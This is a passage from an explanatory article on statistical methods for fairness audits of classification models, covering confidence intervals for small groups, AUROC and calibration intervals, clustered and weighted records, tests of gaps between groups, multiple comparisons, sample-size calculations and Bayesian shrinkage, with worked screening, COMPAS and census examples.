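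The bootstrap looks better in the largest test on medical data. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, fitted a smooth distribution to the real outputs of each of 19 models on each of 12 image classification tasks, and treated it as the truth. They then drew 10,000 artificial test sets at each of several sizes, mostly from 10 to 250 images, and computed intervals by each method. (They ran a parallel study of models that outline organs and tumours.) With 10 images, the median coverage for accuracy was about 95% for Wilson, 91% for the percentile bootstrap and 88% for BCa. Above about 25 images, the differences hardly mattered.

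André and colleagues conclude that the percentile bootstrap is the most robust method across many metrics, while Anglin ranks it among the least accurate. These results are compatible because André and colleagues report the median over many models and use the whole test set as the sample size, while Anglin isolates rates near 100% and counts only the people in the rate's denominator. An FNR for a small group is closer to Anglin's case. The image study also found coverage problems when one class was rare. Balanced accuracy, the average of the sensitivities for each class, needed about three times as many images as plain accuracy to reach 94% coverage. With 50 images, 18 of the 23 worst coverage failures for balanced accuracy came from datasets with unequal classes.

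Good coverage does not make an interval narrow. With 10 images, the intervals for classification were typically about 50 percentage points wide. Anglin gives the number of cases that a 95% Agresti–Coull interval requires:

| True sensitivity | Within 10 points either way | Within 5 points either way |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 61 cases | 245 cases |
| 90% | 40 cases | 145 cases |

In a group with a base rate of 5%, 61 cases means records on about 1,220 members.

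### Intervals for the AUROC

The AUROC is a proportion of pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, and many pairs share a patient. The minority group's 12 sick and 228 healthy patients form 2,736 pairs, but each sick patient appears in 228 of them. Using 2,736 as the sample size in Wilson's formula would therefore make the interval far too narrow.

DeLong's method, the standard one, instead gives each patient a value. A sick patient's value is the share of healthy patients whom the model ranks lower, and a healthy patient's value is the share of sick patients whom the model ranks higher. The variance of the AUROC is the variance of the sick patients' values divided by 12, plus the variance of the healthy patients' values divided by 228. The 12 sick patients usually contribute most of the uncertainty. *powerROC* (2025), a paper on a sample-size calculator, explains that the estimate becomes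 approximately normal as the sample grows, which justifies an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side.

In small samples this plain interval can run past 1. If the group's AUROC is 0.90 with a standard error of 0.06, the interval is 0.78 to 1.02. The remedy is to work on the logit scale:

1. Convert the AUROC, A, to ln(A/(1 − A)), which is 2.20.
2. Divide the standard error by A(1 − A), which gives 0.67.
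3. Compute 2.20 ± 1.96 × 0.67, which is 0.89 to 3.50.
4. Convert both limits back, which gives 0.71 to 0.97.

In *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014) compared the plain and logit intervals in 10,000 simulated datasets per setting. With 20 sick people, 20 healthy people and a true AUROC of about 0.9, the plain interval's coverage was 89%. The logit interval's coverage was about 95% to 96% at every sample size they tried with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, and slightly below 95% with nine healthy people for every sick one. They also tested a shortcut that uses only the AUROC and the total sample size. Its median coverage dropped to 76% at the nine-to-one ratio, because it doesn't account for how few people are sick.

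The logit method does not work when the AUROC is exactly 1. For that case, and for groups of 50 or fewer, *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a paper on a Python audit toolbox, uses Robert Newcombe's method. Like Wilson's method, it computes the standard error from each candidate value rather than from the estimate. The cut-off is based on total group size, so a group of 240 with 12 sick patients would still get DeLong's interval.

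An auditor can also bootstrap the AUROC, but ordinary resampling may leave out one of the two outcomes. In a group of 40 patients, 2 of them sick, about 13% of resamples would contain no sick patients, leaving the AUROC undefined. A stratified bootstrap resamples the sick and healthy patients separately, so both outcomes appear in every resample. It does not help when the model ranks every sick patient above every healthy one, because every resample then has an AUROC of 1.

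### PPV, F1 and calibration

The PPV is an ordinary proportion whose denominator is the number of people flagged, so Wilson's formula applies, as it did to the 9 of 32 in the screening example. The formula does not correct for an artificial base rate. If the auditor had collected equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, the same model would have shown a PPV of about 88% instead of 28%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, or 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. For the minority group it is 18/44, or 0.41. No simple interval formula exists, so auditors use the bootstrap. Anglin simulated F1 with a base rate of 10%. With 30 to 100 people in total, the percentile bootstrap rarely reached even 90% coverage, and with 100 to 300 it was often still below 95%. Adding one artificial person to each of the four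 cells before resampling brought coverage to 95% in almost every case. But Sutariya and Petersen point out that F1 depends on the base rate, so it is a poor metric for comparing groups even with a correct interval.

Calibration poses a different problem because the expected calibration error, a popular summary of it, is biased upward in small groups. To calculate it, an auditor sorts people into bins by predicted risk and averages the absolute difference between predicted and observed frequency. Because the differences are absolute, those due to chance cannot cancel out. In a bin of 24 people whose true and predicted risks are both 10%, chance alone produces an average difference of about 5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points in a bin of 2,400. A perfectly calibrated model therefore looks worse in a smaller group. Sutariya and Petersen provide a corrected version of the measure with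 bootstrap intervals.

For a very small group, the ratio of observed to predicted cases is easier to handle. If the predicted risks of the 240 patients add up to 10 and 12 of them are sick, the ratio is 1.2. Dividing Wilson's limits for the observed share (2.9% and 8.5%) by the average predicted risk (4.2%) gives an approximate interval of 0.7 to 2.0. Because the interval includes 1, we can't tell from these data whether the model overestimates or underestimates the group's risk.

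### Repeated records from one patient

Medical test sets often contain several images of the same patient. If the model fails on one, it will probably fail on the others, so ten images of one patient carry less information than one image each of ten patients. André and colleagues warn that ignoring this generally makes intervals too narrow, but their study does not cover test sets with repeated patients.

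Anglin's simulation uses clustered data, with several texts by the same author in place of several images of the same patient. The simulated classifier averaged 90% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between authors. Samples contained 5 to 50 authors with about 3 or 30 texts each. With 30 texts per author, an Agresti–Coull interval that treated every text as independent contained the true rate only about 65% of the time.

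The correction uses the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the total variance that lies between patients. If each patient contributes B records, the variance of the estimated error rate is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + ρ(B − 1). Dividing the number of records by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose the 12 sick patients each had 10 scans and the model missed 30 of the 120. Wilson's formula applied to 120 scans gives an interval of 18% to 33%. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the effective sample size is 63. To allow for the small number of patients, a further correction multiplies this by (1.96/2.20)², which leaves about 50. Here 2.20 is the value from the t distribution with 11 degrees of freedom that corresponds to 1.96 in the normal distribution. Wilson's interval then widens to 15% to 38%. If ρ were 1, the model would be right on all of a patient's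 scans or wrong on all of them, and the effective sample size before the further correction would be 12, the number of patients.

With 20 authors and 30 texts each, Anglin's adjusted Agresti–Coull interval had 93.0% coverage without the t correction and 94.7% with it. The bootstrap also has to resample whole people. The cluster bootstrap keeps all the records of each person drawn, and its coverage in the same setting was 91.7%, even with artificial observations added. The hierarchical bootstrap also resamples records within each person, and its coverage was 94.7%. With only about three texts per author, the cluster bootstrap was accurate enough, and the hierarchical bootstrap gave needlessly wide intervals. These figures come from a single value of ρ, which will vary in real data.

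An auditor with a fixed budget should therefore add new patients before adding more records from the same patients. In Anglin's calculation for ρ = 0.1, the interval from 400 texts was about 4 points either way with 10 texts per author and 9 points with 50 texts per author. Keeping one record per patient, as Sutariya and Petersen did in their chest X-ray example, is simpler still.

### Unequal sampling weights

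An auditor needs weights when some members of a group were more likely to be sampled than others. Suppose 6 of the 12 sick patients come from a small hospital that supplied all its records, and 6 from a large one that supplied one record in five. Each patient from the large hospital stands for five people. If all three missed patients were at the small hospital, the weighted FNR is 3/36, or 8%. If all three were at the large one, it is 15/36, or 42%.

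Weights also reduce precision. The survey statistician Leslie Kish approximated the effective sample size as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here that is 36²/156, or 8.3 people. Wilson's formula with a rate of 42% and a sample size of 8.3 gives an interval of 16% to 72%.

The approximation works poorly when the weights are closely tied to the errors. This happens if a hospital checks the diagnosis of every flagged patient but only a tenth of the others, because every missed case then has a weight of 10. In that situation the auditor should use survey software or a bootstrap that repeats the sampling scheme. The auditor doesn't need weights to estimate a group's own rate if all its members had the same chance of selection, even if the group was oversampled.

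### How group size affects the metric itself

A rate among 12 people can only change in large steps. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, study how this affects 21 metrics computed from the four-cell table. Twelve people can fill the table in 455 ways. In 13 of these, nobody has the outcome, so the FNR is undefined. F1 is undefined in 91 of the 455 if the software computes it from PPV and sensitivity, but in only one if it uses the single formula above. These are counts of possible tables, not probabilities. Still, an audit that silently drops undefined values, or replaces them with zero, will distort the results of its smallest groups first.

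Briscoe and colleagues also measured the distortion in data on COMPAS, the criminal risk score, and on incomes in the US census. They took ten groups, drew a million random subsamples of each at every size from 5 to 150, and compared each metric with its value in the full group. The distortion was significant below 50 people and negligible by about 100. They call it "sample-size-induced bias" but acknowledge that it isn't bias in the usual statistical sense. In small random samples, the FNR varies widely and in jumps but is not systematically too high or too low. A good interval describes that variation. The figure of 100 also refers to all members of the group, whereas the FNR's denominator includes only the positive cases. A group of 100 with a base rate of 5% has five cases, far too few for a useful FNR.

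Briscoe and colleagues propose checking how unusual a group's result would be if the model performed as it does on everyone else. In the screening example, the model missed 17 of the other 88 sick patients, or 19%. At that rate, 42% of samples of 12 sick patients would contain three or more misses, so the group's 25% miss rate is not unusual. The check treats the 19% as exact, a limitation they leave for future work. They also offer a smoothing method that shrinks a group's result toward those of the other groups.

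### Choosing an interval

The simulations support these choices:

| Metric | Situation | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| FNR, FPR, PPV, accuracy, selection rate | Denominator of 40 or fewer | Wilson |
| The same | Denominator above 40 | Wilson or Agresti–Coull |
| The same | No errors, or nothing but errors | Clopper–Pearson; 3/n as a quick one-sided limit |
| AUROC | More than 50 people | DeLong's standard error on the logit scale |
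| AUROC | 50 or fewer people, or a value of 1 | Newcombe |
| F1 | Any size | Bootstrap with one artificial person per cell |
| Calibration | Few cases | Ratio of observed to predicted cases, with its interval |
| Any simple rate | Several records per person | Effective sample size with the t correction |

Audit reports should give the denominator beside every interval so that readers can see whether the rate is based on 12 people or 1,200. An organisation that must guarantee at least 95% coverage should use Clopper–Pearson throughout, even though its intervals are wider.

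Software does much of this automatically, but its defaults need checking. The meval toolbox uses Wilson intervals for simple rates and the percentile bootstrap for metrics without a formula, where Anglin's warning about small samples applies. SciPy, a widely used Python library, defaults to the BCa bootstrap. *fairmetrics*, a package for the statistical language R by Gao, Smith and colleagues, provides fairness metrics with intervals, but only for attributes with two categories.

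These intervals account only for sampling error. Suppose 4 of the group's 228 patients recorded as healthy were sick but undiagnosed, and the model had not flagged them. The model would then have missed 7 of 16 sick patients, or 44%. Collecting a hundred times as many records with the same diagnostic errors would narrow Wilson's interval to between 23% and 28%, well below the true rate of 44%.

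## Statistical studies of gaps between groups

In the screening example, the model missed 3 of the minority group's 12 sick patients (25%) and 17 of the other 88 (19%). The auditor needs to know whether this difference comes from the model or from chance, but can't tell from the separate Wilson intervals, 9% to 53% and 12% to 29%. Although the second interval lies entirely inside the first, the model could still be missing half the sick people in the minority group and only 15% of the rest.

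### Overlapping intervals

Confidence intervals for two groups' error rates can overlap even when the data show fairly clearly that the rates differ. Suppose a model misses 60 of 200 sick patients in group A and 40 of 200 in group B. The 95% Wilson intervals overlap, at 24% to 37% for group A and 15% to 26% for group B. But the 95% interval for the gap of 10 percentage points runs from 1.5 to 18.3 points, which excludes zero.

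Checking whether two groups' confidence intervals overlap amounts to adding their margins of error, which overstates the margin for the gap. Sampling errors in separate groups are independent, so they rarely both reach the full margin in opposite directions. If the groups' margins are a and b, the margin for the gap is √(a² + b²). Two margins of 6 points therefore give a margin of about 8.5 points for the gap, not 12. With a gap of 10 points, the two groups' intervals would overlap, but the interval for the gap would exclude zero. If the intervals for two separate groups don't overlap, the interval for the gap also excludes zero.

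### Intervals for a difference and a ratio

Newcombe's method for a difference applies this rule to two Wilson intervals. If the measured rates are p₁ and p₂, with Wilson limits l₁ to u₁ and l₂ to u₂, the limits for the gap are

lower = (p₁ − p₂) − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

upper = (p₁ − p₂) + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²)

The gap is smallest when the first rate is lower than measured and the second is higher, so the lower limit uses the distance down from p₁ and up from p₂. The gap between the minority group and the other patients is 5.7 points. The lower limit is 5.7 − √(16.1² + 9.5²), or −13 points, and the upper limit is 5.7 + √(28.2² + 6.9²), or 35 points. Within these limits, the model could be somewhat better for the minority group or much worse.

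The method requires two groups that do not overlap, so an auditor should compare the minority group with everyone else, not with the whole population, which includes it.

*Beyond "Biased or Not"* (Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi, 2026) applied Newcombe's method to a model that predicts which students will graduate. Among students who dropped out, the model wrongly predicted graduation for 67.9% of the women and 61.6% of the men. The gap was 6.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.8 to 15.3. The interval was 18 points wide even though the test set contained roughly 210 dropouts of each sex.

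Some software still uses the Wald formula for differences between proportions. *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R*, a guide to statistical packages, advises against it and notes that one package, cardx, offers only that formula for them.

A ratio can be more informative when errors are rare. Error rates of 2% and 1% differ by only one point, but people in the first group face twice the risk. The usual interval for a ratio works on the logarithmic scale, where the standard error is

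√(1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₂ − 1/n₂)

Here x₁ of n₁ people in the first group, and x₂ of n₂ in the second, received the result in question. In the screening example, the model flagged 32 of 240 minority patients and 138 of the other 760:

1. The selection rates are 13.3% and 18.2%, so their ratio is 0.73.
2. The logarithm of the ratio is −0.309, with a standard error of 0.182.
3. The interval on the logarithmic scale is −0.309 ± 1.96 × 0.182, or −0.665 to 0.047.
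4. Converting back gives 0.51 to 1.05.

*Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) derives a large-sample interval for the same ratio without taking logarithms, so the interval is symmetric around the estimate. The logarithmic method fails if either count is zero.

A ratio below 1 isn't necessarily a fault here, because the disease is rarer in the minority group. A perfect model would flag 5% of the minority and 11.6% of the others, a ratio of 0.43.

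Auditors usually bootstrap to get a confidence interval for a gap in AUROC. To compute intervals for fairness metrics, *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) resamples separately within each combination of outcome and protected group, which keeps the denominators the same in every resample. Choi and colleagues recommend bootstrapping when an auditor can't collect more data, but resampling adds no information about people missing from the data. Anglin's simulations also showed that the bootstrap can perform badly with few cases.

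### Why measured gaps are too large on average

If two groups have the same true rate, chance will sometimes make the first look worse and sometimes the second. Over many audits these differences average out to zero. An auditor who reports only the size of the gap removes the minus signs, so the differences no longer cancel.

*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) calculates the exact effect of sampling error on the absolute gap between groups. Suppose the true rate is 50% in both groups, and the observed rates are based on 500 and 2,000 people. The standard error of the difference is √(0.25/500 + 0.25/2,000), or 2.5 percentage points. The average size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 standard errors, so the expected absolute gap is 1.99 points even though the true gap is zero.

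| Denominators | Average measured gap, true gap 0 | Average measured gap, true gap 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 25 and 100 | 8.9 points | 9.8 points |
| 100 and 400 | 4.5 points | 6.1 points |
| 500 and 2,000 | 2.0 points | 5.0 points |

With groups of 25 and 100 people, a model with no true gap and a model with a 5-point gap produce almost the same measured gap on average. The bias nearly disappears when the true gap is large compared with the sampling error, because chance then rarely reverses the gap's direction.

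Sampling error produces larger apparent gaps when an auditor compares the best and worst of many groups. Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of 80% in each of ten groups, and the auditor measures it on 100 sick people per group. Each measured sensitivity has a standard error of 4 points. The expected distance between the highest and lowest of ten independent normal values is 3.08 standard errors, so the auditor should expect a gap of about 12 points even though the true gap is zero. With two such groups, the expected gap would be 4.5 points.

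*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) requires that metrics used to compare groups of different sizes not be biased by sample size. Many common summaries of disparity don't meet this requirement.

### Correcting the variance across groups

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six ways to summarize gaps between groups, including the difference between the highest and lowest rates, the ratio of highest to lowest, and the variance of the groups' rates. All six came out too high in simulations. This can mislead an auditor who compares disparities across attributes such as language and age. If a model performs equally well for everyone, an audit by 40 languages will tend to show more disparity than an audit by 15 age bands, because each language group is smaller.

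For the variance, Lum and colleagues give an exact expression for the bias. Let group k have true rate μₖ and measured rate Yₖ, with sampling variance σₖ². If there are K separate groups and Ȳ is the mean of their measured rates, the observed variance across groups is

V = [ΣYₖ² − KȲ²] / (K − 1)

The expected square of any estimate is the square of its true value plus its sampling variance. The expected value of ΣYₖ² is therefore Σμₖ² + Σσₖ². The mean Ȳ has a sampling variance of Σσₖ²/K², so the expected value of KȲ² is Kμ̄² + Σσₖ²/K, where μ̄ is the mean of the true rates. Subtracting and dividing by K − 1 gives

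expected V = true variance across groups + (1/K)Σσₖ²

The second term is the mean sampling variance. For the ten groups of 100, the true variance is zero and each sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2/100 = 0.0016. The expected observed variance is therefore 0.0016, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between groups with the same true rate.

To correct V, the auditor estimates each group's sampling variance as Yₖ(1 − Yₖ)/nₖ, where nₖ is the group's denominator, and subtracts the average of these estimates from V. If the result is negative, the auditor reports zero. Lum and colleagues trace this estimator to the statistician William Cochran, who introduced it in 1954. Researchers still use it to measure how much results vary between medical studies.

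Bootstrapping the corrected estimate produces bad intervals because each resample varies around the original sample, which already varies around the true rates. The variance of a resampled rate is μₖ(1 − μₖ)/nₖ × (2 − 1/nₖ), nearly twice the original sampling variance. Subtracting only the original sampling variance leaves about half the bias in place. The "double-corrected" estimator of Lum and colleagues subtracts the full amount from each resample's estimate, using the resampled rates in place of μₖ.

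They tested the three versions on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups. The groups had either 50 members each or between 10 and 90, and their true rates were either all 80% or spread evenly from 10% to 90%. The table shows how often 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance.

| Setting | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
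| Equal rates, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal rates, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal rates, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

Lum and colleagues then used the Adult Income data, records of 48,842 people from a 1994 US census database. They trained a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year and audited it by race and age on the 30% of records held back for testing. The model was 87.3% accurate. Some groups were tiny, with the oldest of the eight age bands making up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. For the true positive rate, the uncorrected intervals suggested clear disparities by both race and age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

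The uncorrected variance doesn't show whether a disparity exists. It is positive unless every group has exactly the same measured rate, so its bootstrap interval will almost always exclude zero. Even with the corrected variance, there may be real disparities when the interval includes zero, and a single variance can't identify which group the model fails. The corrected variance is useful for comparing many candidate models, but the auditor still needs each group's rate.

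### Checking whether an update reduced a gap

Ceross and Zhu study how reliably an audit can support an organisation's claim that retraining made its model fairer. In each of ten reporting periods, the retrained model and the original, "frozen" model score the same new set of labelled people. The auditor measures the absolute gap between two groups' true positive rates under each model, subtracts the frozen model's gap from the retrained model's, and averages the differences over the ten periods. A negative average means that retraining reduced the gap. The auditor repeats the analysis for false positive rates.

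Both estimated gaps are biased upward, but not equally. Suppose the frozen model has no gap and the updated model has a gap of 5 points, measured on 500 and 2,000 people per period. On average, the frozen model's estimated gap is 1.99 points too large and the updated model's only 0.04. The estimated increase therefore averages 3.05 points instead of 5. Averaging ten periods cuts the standard deviation of the estimate to about a third but does not reduce the bias.

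To turn an interval into a verdict, Ceross and Zhu use a decision margin of 0.5 points:

- If the whole interval is below −0.5, the verdict is a reduction.
- If the whole interval is above +0.5, the verdict is an increase.
- If the whole interval is between −0.5 and +0.5, the verdict is a change within the margin.
- Otherwise the audit is inconclusive.

The main comparison is between the percentile bootstrap interval and the "basic" interval, which uses the same resamples but reflects the percentile limits around the original estimate. If the estimate is −2 and the percentile interval runs from −3.2 to +0.2, the basic interval runs from −4.2 to −0.8. Both are 3.4 points wide, but the percentile interval is inconclusive and the basic interval leads to a verdict of reduction.

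Ceross and Zhu simulated 20 updating histories in which the data for one subgroup drifted over time, and audited each history 100 times with 1,250 people per period. They knew the true change in every history, so they could mark each of the 2,000 verdicts right or wrong. A third method was a basic interval built from smaller resamples, with the errors rescaled to match. These are the results for true positive rates:

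| | Percentile | Basic | Basic, smaller resamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 92.20% | 84.55% | 78.55% |
| Correct verdicts | 78 | 376 | 508 |
| False reductions | 0 | 13 | 20 |
| False increases | 3 | 30 | 44 |
| Inconclusive | 1,919 | 1,581 | 1,428 |

Switching from percentile to basic intervals produced almost five times as many correct verdicts and 14 times as many wrong ones. The share of verdicts that were wrong rose from 3.7% to 10.3%. A false reduction is the most worrying error because it gives an organisation unfounded reassurance. Of the 20 false reductions in the last column, eight came from histories in which the gap had grown by more than half a point.

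A second setting, with a different kind of drift, showed the same pattern. Switching from the percentile interval to the basic interval lowered coverage from 94.50% to 88.80% and raised false reductions from 1 to 10. But the percentile interval isn't always better. In 64 simpler simulations with fixed gaps, the basic interval had higher coverage in 19, lower in 41 and the same in 4. When the frozen gap was zero and the updated gap was 5 points, with 500 and 2,000 people per period, the percentile interval contained the true change in 12% of audits and the basic interval in 69%.

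Even in that case, 58% of the percentile audits correctly found an increase and none reached a wrong verdict. An interval can lie entirely above half a point and still miss the true value of 5, so coverage and correct verdicts need separate checks. A more cautious interval, built from Clopper–Pearson limits, contained the true change in every audit of this case but never produced a verdict.

All these simulations compared only two groups, and the updating histories used only logistic regression models. Ceross and Zhu also chose the setting shown in the table after seeing earlier results. The exact percentages may not carry over to other models, but the warning about method probably will, because both intervals were computed from the same data. An auditor who computed both for the 2,000 audits in the table and reported whichever was conclusive would have made 43 false claims, compared with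 3 from the percentile interval alone.

A real reduction in the gap between groups can also hide harm to one of them. Ceross and Zhu audited employment predictions on US census records from 29 states. When they counted every record equally, updating the model rather than leaving it frozen reduced the gap in false positive rates between Black and White people by 0.69 percentage points on average. When they weighted each record by the number of people it represents, updating increased the gap by 0.53 points. The updated model had a higher false positive rate for Black people than the frozen one in both cases, by 0.56 points without weighting and 1.06 points with it.

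### Testing many groups

An audit of 20 groups involves at least 20 comparisons. If the model treats all the groups equally and each of 20 independent tests has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The credit-scoring study, which covers four protected attributes and three regions, doesn't adjust for multiple comparisons, so it doesn't treat its regional fairness results as confirmatory.

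The simplest adjustment, Bonferroni's, limits the chance of one or more false flags by dividing the permitted chance by the number of tests. With 20 groups and a permitted chance of 10%, the auditor flags only groups with a p-value of 0.005 or less. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the group had no disparity.) This adjustment will miss many real disparities.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.005, the second with 0.010, the third with 0.015 and so on. The auditor then flags the group with the last p-value at or below its cutoff, along with every group before it. If the smallest five p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.045, and the rest are above 0.10, the procedure flags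 four groups, while Bonferroni's method would flag one.

Cherian and Candès (2024) argue in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* that the right way to control errors depends on what the auditor wants to claim. Flagging a group means claiming that the model's disparity for it exceeds a tolerance. A false flag leads to an unnecessary investigation, so they allow a limited share of flags to be false, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Certifying a group means claiming that the model performs adequately for it. A false certificate may leave people exposed to harm, so they limit the chance of issuing even one.

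For certification, they compute bounds that hold for all groups at once. They use a bootstrap, resampling the test data hundreds of times and recording the largest error in any group's estimated disparity each time, after scaling the errors so that the smallest groups don't dominate. A high percentile of those largest errors then sets the margin for every group. Unlike Bonferroni's method, this accounts for overlap between groups, such as women and women under 25. However, the bounds for small groups are wide.

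Cherian and Candès applied both approaches to COMPAS, using ProPublica's data on 6,781 defendants and groups formed from race, sex and age. They flagged groups whose FPR was more than 5 points above average, with a false discovery rate of 10%. Among Black defendants, the flagged groups were the younger ones. Nearly every group of defendants under 25 was flagged regardless of race, a pattern that the original comparison of Black and White defendants could not have shown.

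They also tested the developer's defence that a high-risk label was no less accurate for Black defendants. With 90% confidence, the PPV was at least 1.87 points higher for Black than for White defendants. But the audit flagged women, women under 25 and White women under 25 for a PPV more than 5 points below average.

These guarantees are approximate in small samples. In one simulation with a permitted error rate of 10%, the method issued at least one false certificate in 17% of trials with 400 records, and in 9.5% with 1,600. The method also missed many groups that deserved certificates. In a second simulation, it certified 15% of them with 100 records and 71% with 1,600. On census income data, the flagging procedure was more conservative than it needed to be, with a false discovery rate that never exceeded 4.5%.

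### How many people a comparison needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a gap that really exists. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of people an audit needs. For two groups of equal size, it simplifies to

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ₁² + σ₂²) / (gap − tolerated gap)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false alarm rate and the 0.84 to 80% power. For sensitivity s, σ² is s(1 − s) if n counts only people with the outcome. Suppose the auditor wants to detect a sensitivity of 80% in one group against 90% in the other, and tolerates no gap:

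n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.10² = 196

The audit needs about 200 people with the outcome in each group. At a base rate of 5%, it therefore needs records on about 4,000 members of each group. Singh and colleagues include this conversion in their formula by dividing σ² by the base rate.

If the auditor tolerates a gap of 5 points and wants to show that the real gap exceeds it, the difference in the denominator halves and the required sample size quadruples. Each group would then need nearly 16,000 members to include about 785 people with the outcome.

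Unequal group sizes can be more efficient than equal ones. Singh and colleagues recommend allocating records in proportion to each group's σ, which is larger when the base rate is low. If the base rate is 5% in the group with 80% sensitivity and 20% in the other, the first group should supply 73% of the records. The total then falls from about 5,730 with equal groups to about 4,750.

Extra records from the majority can't make up for a lack of cases in the minority. With 12 sick minority patients and 88 sick majority patients, the chance of detecting a difference between a sensitivity of 80% in the minority and 90% in the majority is only about 13%. An unlimited supply of majority patients would raise it to about 14%.

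### When the interval is too wide to decide

A serious objection to reporting intervals is that it would give the least protection to the groups with the least data. Small groups nearly always have wide intervals, so an institution can answer almost any evidence of harm to a minority by pointing out that the interval includes zero.

The mistake in that reply, which Choi and colleagues warn against, is to treat a failure to detect a gap as evidence that there is none. *KAISEN*, an audit tool tested on synthetic patients, shows how easily this happens. It lists three possible explanations for a clean audit, all of which produce the same printed result: there is no disparity, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect anything.

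The test covered 16 simulated diseases and 15 attributes, such as race, income and housing. For each attribute, it measured the largest gap between any two groups in true or false positive rates. The largest gap by age averaged 11 points and was not statistically significant for any disease. But the smallest age group had only about 30 patients with the disease, so the test could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more. The gap by race was larger than the gap by food security, 27 points against 19, but it was significant for only 11 diseases, while the food-security gap was significant for all 16. The smallest racial group had about nine patients with the disease, and the smaller food-security group had 123.

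*KAISEN* therefore prints the number of cases in the smallest group and the minimum detectable gap beside each result. In the screening example, the minimum detectable gap in FNR is about 34 points, assuming a rate of 20% in both groups. Readers can see from this figure that an audit that finds no significant gap does not establish that the model is fair.

The minimum detectable gap helps interpret a negative result, but it isn't a reason to dismiss a positive one. For 12 of the 15 attributes, the measured gap was below this minimum, and *KAISEN* labels these underpowered. Seven of them nevertheless had significant gaps for all 16 diseases. The minimum is set high enough to give 80% power, so a gap about 70% as large can still be significant.

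Very large gaps involving tiny groups also need careful interpretation. The largest gap in the benchmark, 70 points, appeared when cases were grouped by both race and insurance. This produced 14 groups, the smallest with about three cases. *KAISEN* did not test the gap for significance, and part of it is probably upward bias from comparing the best and worst of many small groups.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor fixes a decision margin in advance, say 5 points, and concludes that the groups are similar only if the whole interval for the gap lies within it. Singh and colleagues suggest that internal auditors may prefer this arrangement, since it lets them conclude that a model is fair. Together with the ordinary test for a gap, it gives an audit three possible verdicts:

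| Missed cases | Gap and 95% interval | Verdict with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 600 of 2,000 and 400 of 2,000 | 10 points (7.3 to 12.7) | Material gap |
| 420 of 2,000 and 400 of 2,000 | 1 point (−1.5 to 3.5) | Within the margin |
| 60 of 200 and 40 of 200 | 10 points (1.5 to 18.3) | Inconclusive |
| 3 of 12 and 17 of 88 | 5.7 points (−13 to 35) | Inconclusive |

In the third row, the data show that a gap exists but not that it exceeds 5 points. The auditor should report both facts.

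Choosing the margin is a matter of judgment rather than statistics. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* leaves it to experts in the field to decide how large a difference is a problem and how much certainty is required. Ceross and Zhu add that the people affected should have a say, and that the auditor must fix the margin before seeing the results. Singh and colleagues suggest using the disparity under existing practice as a guide. Without such rules, a developer could choose a margin wide enough for the model to pass.

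Showing that two groups have similar error rates takes far more data than detecting a large gap. If the true sensitivity is 80% in both groups, an audit needs about 1,350 people with the outcome in each group to have an 80% chance that the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference falls within 5 points of zero. At a base rate of 5%, that means about 27,000 people per group, so audits of most small groups will be inconclusive.

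If a model stays in use until somebody demonstrates harm, its owner benefits from having little data on minorities. Requiring the owner to show first that any gap between groups is within the margin gives the owner a reason to collect more data, because having too little would then count against the model.

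## Estimates that borrow information from outside the group

A hospital with 12 sick minority patients may need years to collect enough cases to narrow its FNR interval of 9% to 53%. Statistical methods can narrow it sooner by using other information, such as error rates in other groups or records whose outcomes nobody has checked. These methods assume that the group resembles the rest of the data in some way, which may be wrong if the model performs unusually badly for the group.

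### Shrinking a single rate

Suppose earlier audits found that the model misses about 10% of sick patients in comparable groups. The auditor can treat this as a prior worth 20 observations, as though 20 earlier patients had included 2 missed and 18 detected. In the beta-binomial model this prior is a Beta(2, 18) distribution, and updating it only requires adding the new counts. With 3 missed and 9 detected patients it becomes Beta(5, 27), whose mean is

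5/32 = (12/32) × 25% + (20/32) × 10% = 15.6%

The prior pulls the estimate from 25% down to about 16% because it has more weight than the data. The 95% Bayesian interval is 5% to 30%, just over half as wide as the Wilson interval. This pull toward the prior is called shrinkage, and it weakens as data accumulate. If the model had missed 300 of 1,200 patients, the estimate with the same prior would be 24.8%.

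The Jeffreys interval also uses a prior, but one worth only one observation. A Beta(2, 18) prior is much stronger. It puts 95% probability on an FNR between 1% and 26%, so an auditor who adopts it has almost ruled out a rate of 50% before seeing any of the group's patients.

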